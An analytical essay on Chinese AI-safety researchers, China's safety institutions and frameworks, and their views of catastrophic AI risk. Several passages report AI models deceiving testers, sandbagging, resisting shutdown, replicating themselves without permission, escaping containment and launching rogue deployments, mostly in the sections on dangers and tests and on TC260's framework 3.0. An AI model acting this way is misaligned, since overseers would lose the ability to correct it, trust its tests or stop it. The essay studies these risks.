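# Chinese AI-safety researchers' case for China to initiate AI governance, and its relation to Western safety thinking

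## Who are China's AI-safety researchers, and what counts as a China-initiated action?

Since the late 2010s, a small group of Chinese scientists has warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They are mostly concerned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One outcome they describe is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Governance scholars and former diplomats have since joined them, and members of the group have proposed steps that China could take. Some of these would be China-initiated actions, meaning steps on AI safety or governance that China begins without waiting for the United States.

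The group has famous members, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe its position as a minority one in a policy community focused mostly on development and competitiveness. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

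### The scientists, the scholars and Concordia AI

Andrew Yao (姚期智) is probably the most prominent of the computer scientists. He is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and heads the School of Artificial Intelligence and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the 2024 World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event where China presents its main AI governance proposals, Yao compared AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

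Zeng Yi (曾毅) is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which evaluates Chinese models. He told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, includes the remark in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a deliberately one-sided memo that collects statements showing Chinese willingness to cooperate.

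The scientists Zhou Bowen, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen have led state-backed laboratories. Zhou (周伯文) directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and argues for a "45-degree law", under which safety and capability should rise at the same rate. Huang (黄铁军), a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Gao (高文), who was director of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen in 2024, wrote a 2021 paper with Huang and others on the risks of artificial general intelligence. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter Logogram, Zhou's laboratory produces much of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous capabilities, while BAAI has produced little safety research despite Huang's comments on safety in interviews.

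Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) was president of the search company Baidu and is now a chair professor at Tsinghua. In a December 2025 lecture, Zhang said the threat of AI misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had already risen from "low" to "medium".

Among the governance scholars, Xue Lan (薛澜) has the longest record inside government. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, advises the State Council (China's cabinet), and chaired the advisory body whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to always remain under human control. Fu Ying (傅莹), a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and makes the diplomatic case for cooperation on catastrophic risks. Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, served with Zeng on the UN's High-Level Advisory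 Body on AI. Scholars at that university published a draft AI law in 2024 and have since called for emergency procedures and legal accountability for extreme risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organisation, not a university institute or state laboratory. Its founder and chief executive is Brian Tse, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site. Concordia hosts a safety forum at WAIC, runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and wrote a risk management framework with Zhou's laboratory. It also publishes an English-language newsletter that many foreigners rely on for news of Chinese AI safety. Because Concordia works in the field it reports on, it has an interest in the field's growth, but its reports are detailed and often quite sceptical about official announcements.

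### Professors who advise the state

In China, according to Singer and colleagues, academics are a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership, and they often advise senior officials directly. University presidents are generally also Party officials, so research priorities stay close to national ones. Someone like Xue can therefore hold a chair, run an institute and advise the cabinet without anyone seeing a conflict, which may seem odd to readers used to American or British universities.

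In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up a working group on the subject and made Zhou its chair. The vice-chairs come from institutions such as the national cyber emergency response team and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on frontier risks before they arrive. Because Zhou chairs the group that drafts national standards, this call is closer to an agenda than to a laboratory director's opinion, though it is still far from a standard.

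Public warnings about AI risk may not reflect what the speaker believes. Logogram suggests that Chinese experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and that some at times repeat messages they have been told to promote. They can speak more freely where the leadership has not settled on a view. Some foreigners' suspicion that the warnings are a show for outsiders seems unlikely to be right, since most of the remarks Logogram examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many were for exclusively Chinese audiences. It is plausible, though, that some scientists talk about AI risk to look like far-sighted members of a global elite. Logogram sensibly treats newer and shallower engagement with the subject as more suspect.

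If a Chinese scientist warns of loss of control, that is decent evidence of what the scientist thinks, but almost nothing can be inferred if the same scientist never criticises the government's AI policy.

It also matters who issued a statement. Yao's remark about elimination represents only Yao, a statement from an expert body represents that body, and only a law, regulation or official position commits the Chinese state. These are easily confused. For example, MIRI's memo presents the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 as a statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which did post the text on its website. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that the plan was issued under the WAIC banner, not directly by the central government, and that no government body had publicly taken responsibility for carrying it out. A lively debate among experts also doesn't mean that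 the government is responsive to it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* judges that much of the academic discussion has had limited influence on policymaking.

### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", the absence of accidents and harm, and "security", protection from hostile acts. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, borrows a distinction in which safety is about whether a system will harm its surroundings, and security is about whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and crime. The change is barely visible in Chinese because both words are usually translated as *anquan*.

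Zhao, who works on engineering at Wuhan University, wants colleagues to use a different word for security, *anbao* (安保). This engineer's distinction does not capture another meaning of *anquan* in official Chinese, where it is also the word in "national security", which includes threats to political order. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, notes that balancing development with *anquan* is one of Xi Jinping's core messages.

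China has required *anquan* assessments of generative AI since 2023, but Singer and colleagues describe their main purpose as preventing politically sensitive content. "Security assessments" would be a closer translation than "safety assessments", which an English-speaking reader will probably take to mean tests for catastrophic risk, such as whether a model helps people build weapons or deceives its operators. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses answers from Chinese models that show the effect of this kind of control. Asked about exchange programmes for Uyghurs, models from DeepSeek and from Zhipu, which regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings, offered no programmes and gave a set text about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures.

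*Anquan* sometimes means safety in the English sense rather than censorship, as it plainly does when Chinese scientists discuss AI safety institutes or the loss of control. Many official texts are ambiguous, and a careful translator may have to keep the ambiguity, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* does by writing "safety/security".

### How China got its counterpart to the AI safety institutes

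Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng and Zhou are all involved in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network of Chinese institutions that represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Its history starts with the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British and American governments announced institutes there to test frontier models. China attended and signed the summit declaration but had no such institute. A year later, ten governments and blocs launched an international network of institutes in San Francisco, without China as a member. DigiChina thinks this was at least partly because China had no institute, but concedes that the back story is unclear.

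By then several people in China wanted a Chinese AI safety institute. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American-based scientist Max Tegmark raised the subject. In July the Party leadership called for an *anquan* supervision system for AI, without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai founded institutes, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese national institute. At the United Nations in September, Zeng showed a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No announcement followed until February 2025, when CnAISDA appeared at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the side event, and Fu introduced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers in a newspaper article.

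Its eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation (where Zeng works), and two bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a technical think tank.

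China formed a network of existing organisations, whereas Britain and the United States had built new government agencies. Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition let the government avoid choosing among competing institutions and decide later who should handle frontier AI at home. This is an inference by outside observers, but the competition among institutions in 2024 makes it persuasive. Canada, France and India had also spread the job across existing organisations, so the arrangement is less specific to China than it looks.

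The network's job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. It does not test models itself or impose binding requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, but they were already doing so before CnAISDA existed. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff, while CnAISDA seemed in June 2025 to have no separate staff or budget. Its name is also a compromise, with "safety" placed before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

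CnAISDA's standing has since become somewhat firmer. In July 2025 it organised the first WAIC plenary devoted to safety, where an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body, said the founding institutions had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI calls this the first public confirmation by an official. That October, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the Carnegie researchers still found no dedicated staff or budget. They described what China had built as more an engagement platform than a supervision system.

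That description still fits. On July 18, 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door evening at WAIC on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, with more than 70 participants, including members of British, American, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists the same eight founding institutions and describes a "collaborative network" for dialogue and cooperation. Yao presented new work on automated model evaluation, but it came from a Tsinghua team. There is no sign that CnAISDA has acquired authority to test or approve models.

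### Three ways for China to go first

China can bind itself first, by adopting a rule that constrains its own companies or agencies whether or not anyone else follows. A 2026 regulation does this on a small scale by banning services that offer minors a virtual partner or family member, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The rule has little to do with frontier AI, but it is binding and does not depend on any other country. The AI clause that China added to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 does not meet this standard, since Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it.

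China can also convene others. A host chooses the subject and the guests, and attendees don't have to commit to anything. In April 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026), a Beijing-based organisation, held a forum on AI security and governance in Hong Kong, and the guests included the chief engineer of China's internet regulator.

China can also put forward a proposal for others to accept, amend or ignore. On the day of the Hong Kong forum, 16 Chinese scientific associations issued an initiative for an open and inclusive global framework on AI, as Jiang (2026) reported for China Daily in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*. Associations can make a proposal or hold a meeting without committing the government to anything, since only the state can bind the country.

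One kind of action can lead to another. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was only a Chinese proposal in July 2025, and a year later it opened in Shanghai with 29 founding members, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported. CnAISDA is harder to classify because Chinese institutions built it, but as a counterpart to bodies that Britain and the United States had started, largely so that China could join conversations already under way. The meetings it now hosts are a clearer case of convening.

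Joint statements with Western scientists are not China-initiated actions, even when Chinese scientists help organise them. Yao, Xue and Fu have all signed statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists agree on a text together and no government takes on an obligation. China signed the Bletchley Declaration as a state, but Britain called the meeting.

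## What dangers from AI do Chinese researchers describe?

A joint statement contains only what all its signatories could accept, but in their own speeches and papers, Chinese researchers describe rather different dangers. Some expect the worst dangers decades from now, while one thinks people have already lost control. Their remedies range from holding back the most advanced AI to building stronger defences while development continues.

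### Superintelligence

Zeng Yi fears superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that there is a long-term risk of human extinction because people have not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so may take decades. In a March 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. On this view, it could harm people out of indifference, as people do to ants when they build roads over their nests.

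None of these remarks includes a date for superintelligence. Zeng recommends caution. He signed the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause and, two months later, the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk. China Daily's *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (2026) excerpts an interview in which he and a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, discussed why safety should be the top priority. In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. If protection could take decades and nobody knows how to provide it, his implied advice is not to build superintelligence any time soon. Zeng has made much the same case for three years to diplomats, Americans and Chinese newspaper readers, so he is probably not saying it just to please one audience.

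Huang Tiejun, who has written since 2015 about machines that surpass the brain, is far more hopeful. According to Logogram, Huang argued in a 2015 article that a machine "superbrain" could overtake people because its parts can outperform neurons and it can run without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve itself. He hoped that such a mind would be less narrow than a human one, but admitted that he might be too optimistic.

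The 2021 paper that Huang wrote with Gao Wen and others is gloomier. It traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram finds the paper's use of "consciousness" muddled. In one passage the word seems to mean the ability to learn as efficiently as people do. In another it seems to mean something close to what English-speaking researchers call scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals. "Consciousness" and "self-awareness" come up often in Chinese writing on AI risk, but they don't necessarily refer to inner experience.

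Huang still predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human can, will arrive around 2045. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, such as fertiliser pollution, and counts the flood of poor AI-written text as slow.

Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, but in mid-2025 he said that the right answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. These positions fit together awkwardly, but they don't strictly contradict each other, because a pause could give people time to make the shields. He has also called for spending as much on responding to risks as on development, though he doubts that anyone will.

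### Losing control before superintelligence

Zhang Bo (张钹) is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and one of the founders of AI research in China. In a 2022 speech, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks whose behaviour people can't reliably predict, explain or correct, which is a much less severe loss of control than being unable to shut a system down. Zhang also fears the more severe kind, and has said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

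Zhang wants rigorous evaluation and supervision from research through to use to prevent accidents, and legal constraints and public scrutiny to prevent deliberate misuse. In the longer run, he hopes for a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of older expert systems with learning from data. He doesn't think any of this can give people complete control, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem.

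In 2022 Zhang dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons, but others have since raised it as a concern. According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), who heads the think tank CAICT, warned in July 2025 that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

In June 2025, Andrew Yao warned, as quoted by MIRI, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He gave no year. If he is right, this undermines the usual remedy of testing, since a model that can deceive its testers can pass a test without being safe. Yao called for attention to existential risks, and his warning suggests a need to check models in a way that doesn't rely on what they report about themselves. Zhang Ya-Qin expects AGI to take another 15 to 20 years, but Concordia AI reports that in his December 2025 lecture he described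 deception as a problem that is already increasingly prominent. He added that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will set off chains of failures that nobody can predict.

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, described a faster way that people could lose control of AI. He spoke at WAIC in July 2025, three months after briefing the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, on AI. Zheng argued that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself. Once AI runs its own training, he expects its progress to speed up, perhaps beyond what people can predict or control. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable, with little human direction. Huang had listed the same ability in 2015 as one reason machines might surpass people. Zheng also warned that companies and countries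 that rush to deploy AI for a temporary advantage will probably weaken human oversight, which implies that they should deploy it more slowly. He made these points on one slide of a longer talk, and Concordia AI had not seen him speak publicly on frontier safety before, so the talk is weaker evidence of conviction than Zeng's record.

Zhou Bowen worries more about the gap between AI's capabilities and its safety than about any single disaster, and he proposed the 45-degree law to stop that gap from growing. He aims to build safety into models during development. The paper that introduced the law sorts safety techniques into three layers: training that makes a model roughly follow human values, tools for intervening in the model, and the model's ability to reflect on its own values. At WAIC in 2025, Zhou added a scale of AI systems from L1 to L5 and said that a system at L4, which could outperform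 99% of human experts in many fields, should be able to reflect on itself in this way.

Taken literally, the law requires developers to hold back capability whenever safety lags, but Zhou's own projects all work on safety. Logogram also doubts that those projects are very new. It finds that the training of SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's main example of a model with safety built in, doesn't obviously differ from ordinary training, and that several techniques in the three layers are still research goals.

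The fear of losing control of AI also exists in China's national-security community. Li Yan (李艳) directs a technology institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading security think tank. In a 2025 interview that Concordia AI summarised, Li named the loss of control over self-learning systems as one global danger and strategic misjudgement between great powers as another. She feared that without ways to manage a crisis, rivals who misread each other could slide into a confrontation they can't stop. The interview was sharply critical of the United States, so people can worry about losing control of AI without sympathising with the American view of it.

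### CAICT's case for worrying about other things first

In November 2025 CAICT published a 58-page report that recognises loss of control as a risk but gives it "medium-low priority". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT rates each risk by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology behind it is. Severe harms that are likely and already appear in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from customer-service chatbots get medium priority because they are common but not very severe. Loss of control over AGI ranks lower because, although it would be extremely severe, CAICT considers it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. CAICT still wants long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

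This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors, and CAICT had evidence that nearer dangers were real. It tested 15 open-weight coding models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, and rated two as high risk and nine as medium. In one group of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. CAICT also takes a broad view of near-term danger. ChinAI notes that CAICT and the company Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and called this a new type of "content security risk", which is *anquan* in the political sense.

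The scheme has two weaknesses as a guide to catastrophic risk, though. The main reason to think loss of control unlikely soon is that the technology is immature, so by counting both likelihood and maturity, CAICT marks the risk down twice for largely the same reason. The scheme also doesn't consider how long a remedy takes. If Zeng is right that protection against superintelligence could take decades to develop, a low chance of disaster in the next few years is a poor reason to delay the work.

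Events in 2026 have also weakened the claim about likelihood. METR, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents these companies used internally could plausibly launch a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any person knowing about it, and that they might also have a motive to do so. In September TC260, the Chinese standards body, wrote that AI had shown a trend towards recursive self-improvement. Its framework also covered industry reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately underperforming in tests and breaking out of containment. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) counted "the loss-of-control incidents of the past six months" among once-hypothetical risks that are now concrete.

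CAICT placed loss of control as a whole in a distant category, but smaller versions of it occurred within about a year. The "unlikely soon" premise no longer holds for incidents that people can still contain, and it looks weaker for catastrophic ones. A defender of CAICT's ranking could fairly answer that it concerned AGI, and that a minimal rogue deployment is far from a machine nobody can stop. None of these documents describes a permanent loss of control.

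In February 2026, three months after the ranking, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. This was in some ways a return to the first version, from April 2024, which included a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The new categories don't mean much until CAICT publishes scores for them. The results it published during 2025 covered only false answers and coding models, and its first results for 2026 dealt with agents on personal devices.

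### What Chinese tests of frontier models have found

The broadest Chinese measurements come from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025. It compares models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on the risks of cyberattacks, biological harm, chemical harm and loss of control. Concordia AI tests the models on published benchmarks, some for capability (such as knowledge that would help an attacker) and others for safety (such as honesty, or how often a model refuses harmful requests). Models that combine high capability with low safety cause the most concern.

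Concordia AI's summary of the first round, *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reports that the highest risk index reached by any model rose over a year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were far more capable than others but about equally safe. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as proprietary ones. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk, while the risk from DeepSeek's models rose and then fell in the three misuse categories. This result is easier to trust because a Chinese organisation has little to gain from rating two American model families as the safest.

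The loss-of-control figure needs more careful interpretation than the others because one of the tests behind it measures honesty. The test is included because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions. Only four models scored above 80 points on it, and 30% scored below 50. These results are worrying and directly relevant to Yao's warning about deception, but a model that gives dishonest answers in a test is still far from escaping its operators.

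The report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the home page of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. Developers were therefore making no progress in the category that CAICT had ranked low. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at WAIC on July 19, 2026, and reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The increases in the first round were much smaller, at 17% to 50%. Part of the later rise may come from changes to the platform, so its direction is more reliable than its size.

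The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests AI models against red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours a system must never reach, and yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. In July 2025 it published results for 18 leading models, none of which had crossed a red line. The following February it issued an updated report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), because AI was changing so quickly.

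A separate study from the laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. The researchers set up situations in which a model might benefit from copying itself, such as when it was about to lose computing resources. More than half of the 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication. Because the situations were staged, this is weaker evidence than an escape in ordinary use would be, but unlike an honesty score, it is direct evidence of the behaviour that Zhang Bo and Zheng fear.

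Other results were more reassuring. In 2025 the laboratory and two partners tested seven frontier models on realistic cyberattack tasks, and none got past real defences. That finding is probably out of date, because Microsoft's December 2026 paper cites AI-assisted discovery of critical vulnerabilities.

### How common is the concern?

No published survey seems to show how likely Chinese AI researchers as a group think a catastrophe is. The best-known worldwide survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment is. It used three versions of the question, and the most general one had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Those figures cover the whole field and can't be read as a Chinese average.

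The closest evidence about China is second-hand. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with elite researchers about whether AI that improves itself might suddenly advance much faster. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there. One described Chinese companies as "very application oriented" and interested in making money. The study calls its international findings speculative because the data are so limited, but they suggest that Zheng's concern about recursive self-improvement was unusual among his colleagues, at least when the interviews took place.

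In the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, students at elite Chinese universities ranked AI lowest among possible threats to human existence, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. About 31% reported concern about AI, and on balance the students leaned against a six-month pause. Some of them will become researchers, but their answers are a poor guide to what experienced researchers think. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) surveyed 566 people from many fields online about the pause letter. Zeng, who founded the center, had signed the letter.

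Judging a field by the people who turn up to discuss AI risk can be misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a Harvard event nearly the same question about extinction that AI researchers had answered in 2023. The audience's median answer before the event started was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain part of the gap, but the paper also points to self-selection. The Chinese scientists best known for worrying about AI are self-selected in much the same way, since journalists and foreign visitors hear mostly from those who choose to speak at safety forums.

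Views differ widely even within a single institution. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua (CISS), argued in April 2025 that China and the United States should build trust to address the existential risks of AI. An article on the CISS website treats "existential risks" as an American emphasis that makes Silicon Valley's companies look like essential partners in controlling AI. Gao Wen signed the 2021 paper on AGI risks but still puts development first.

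Yao, Zeng and Zhou are therefore good evidence that a Chinese scientist can reach the top of the profession while warning of catastrophe, but weak evidence of what ordinary researchers at Alibaba or a provincial university believe. The little available data suggests that most such researchers are less worried.

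## What do they propose that China do at home?

The scientists who worry about a catastrophe have drafted fairly detailed measures for China to take at home. Their own frameworks are voluntary. The rules that bind Chinese developers come from the state and mostly deal with other risks, so a lot depends on whether regulators could add the researchers' tests to them.

### Yellow lines and red lines

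The simplest of these proposals is Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law", under which an AI system's safety and capability should increase equally. On a graph of safety against capability, equal gains follow a 45-degree line. But the two have no common unit, so nobody can really measure whether a model is on the line.

In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), Zhou and his co-authors also proposed early-warning yellow lines, which are easier to apply and which the Shanghai AI Laboratory now uses in its tests. A model below the line would need only basic testing, while one above it would need stricter safeguards and stronger evidence that it is safe. The researchers meant this to extend existing company policies, such as that of the American developer Anthropic, so the idea is partly Western.

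In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework based on yellow and red lines, as an example for developers of general-purpose models to follow. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe its main parts. For biological weapons, a developer would apply it roughly like this:

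1. **Identify the risk.** The developer works out how its model could contribute to a catastrophe. In this case, the model might help someone with little training to obtain a dangerous pathogen.
2. **Set the lines.** The framework's red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The yellow line is at a lower level of ability, where there is still time to respond.
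3. **Evaluate the model.** Before training, the developer predicts the model's abilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. Before release, it runs tests such as WMDP-Bio, which covers hazardous biological knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers skills used in biological research. After release, it keeps monitoring.
4. **Place the model in a zone.** The model is in the green zone below the yellow line, in the yellow zone between the two lines, and in the red zone beyond the red line.
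5. **Act.** A model in the green zone needs only basic precautions. For a model near or past the yellow line, the developer adds protections and oversight before proceeding. If a model crosses the red line, the developer may have to restrict further development or withhold it from the public.

The third step is the weakest in this example. The red line concerns what people could do with the model's help, but the two tests measure what the model knows. A model might answer exam questions about viruses very well but be little help in a laboratory, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues recommend human uplift studies, in which researchers measure how much further people get with a model than with other available tools. These studies are slower and more expensive, but they come closer to measuring what the red line describes.

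*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports the laboratory's July 2025 results for seven areas of risk. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The framework therefore implies that the developers of most leading models should already have been adding protections against manipulation, though nothing obliged them to.

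Other Chinese groups have since produced frameworks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Zeng Yi published in February 2026 with colleagues at his Beijing institute and elsewhere, combines tests for frontier risks with a governance framework. That November, Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Three of its eight contributors work at Z.AI. Their involvement is encouraging because the company had promised at an international summit in 2024 to publish a safety framework and had not done so by December 2025. A company that helps to write a framework is more likely to use it, though it can drop a voluntary one at any time.

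### The AI Safety Governance Framework, from 2024 to 2026

The standards body TC260 publishes a different document with a similar name, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has issued a version every September since 2024, during China's annual cybersecurity week. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) overstates the framework's status by attributing version 3.0 to "the Chinese government". The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), attributes it to TC260, which worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies.

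The framework therefore has official backing but isn't law. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state-television interview on a Hangzhou news site, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng (文禹衡) called it guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That probably gives companies a reason to pay attention to it.

Some of the worried researchers also have a way to influence TC260, since Concordia AI joined Zhou's working group there in 2026. This doesn't show that Zhou or Concordia AI wrote any particular clause of version 3.0.

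TC260 briefly mentioned both biological misuse and loss of control in version 1.0, from September 2024. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 warned that AI could help malicious actors gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, and that in an extreme case AI might become self-aware and escape human control. It classed loss of control as a "derivative" risk, along with job losses and the electricity use of data centres. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, still credited this version with "substantial treatment" of frontier risks, which suggests that earlier official Chinese documents had said little about them.

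TC260 went considerably further in version 2.0, in September 2025. It made preventing loss of control a governance principle and called for more agreement on tackling the problem together. Its technical measures included kill switches, and it advised developers to keep a way to restore earlier versions of a model. Zhang and colleagues report that TC260 also recognised that AI systems inevitably absorb knowledge with both peaceful and military uses during training. It warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that the knowledge could spread, not that an AI system could resist its operators. If models absorb this knowledge in training, developers can't solve the problem just by watching for suspicious users.

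Version 2.0 also introduced a way of grading risks by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. TC260 called for a national system for assessing AI safety as well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought this recommendation particularly notable, but pointed out that the science of measuring AI risks was still immature everywhere, including China.

By version 3.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, dated September 14, 2026, TC260 was describing early signs of loss of control as having already appeared. The framework covers the reports of models resisting shutdown and the trend towards recursive self-improvement, and it also has a general entry on models that depart from expected behaviour. Such models may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 concludes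 that this behaviour makes systems harder to interrupt and safety tests harder to trust, which is essentially Andrew Yao's worry about deception.

TC260 still classes an escape from human control as a derivative risk, but it lists deception and unauthorised behaviour among the inherent defects of models, alongside "hallucination" (making things up). An engineer who reads the list would treat deception and unauthorised behaviour as faults to fix now.

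Much of the rest of version 3.0 is about agents. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate task might overstep its rules, decide on its own to attack a computer system and cause a large incident without warning. It adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents and calls for study of shared norms for catastrophic AI risks.

Biological misuse was less prominent among the changes. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), named autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement as the risks that the update specifically addresses. But four days before the release, an AI Safety in China brief reported in its headline that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The available evidence suggests that the main step on biological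 misuse came in version 2.0 and the one on loss of control in version 3.0.

Version 3.0 still reflects priorities beyond those of safety researchers. TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks, which makes sense only if *anquan* ("safety") also means national security.

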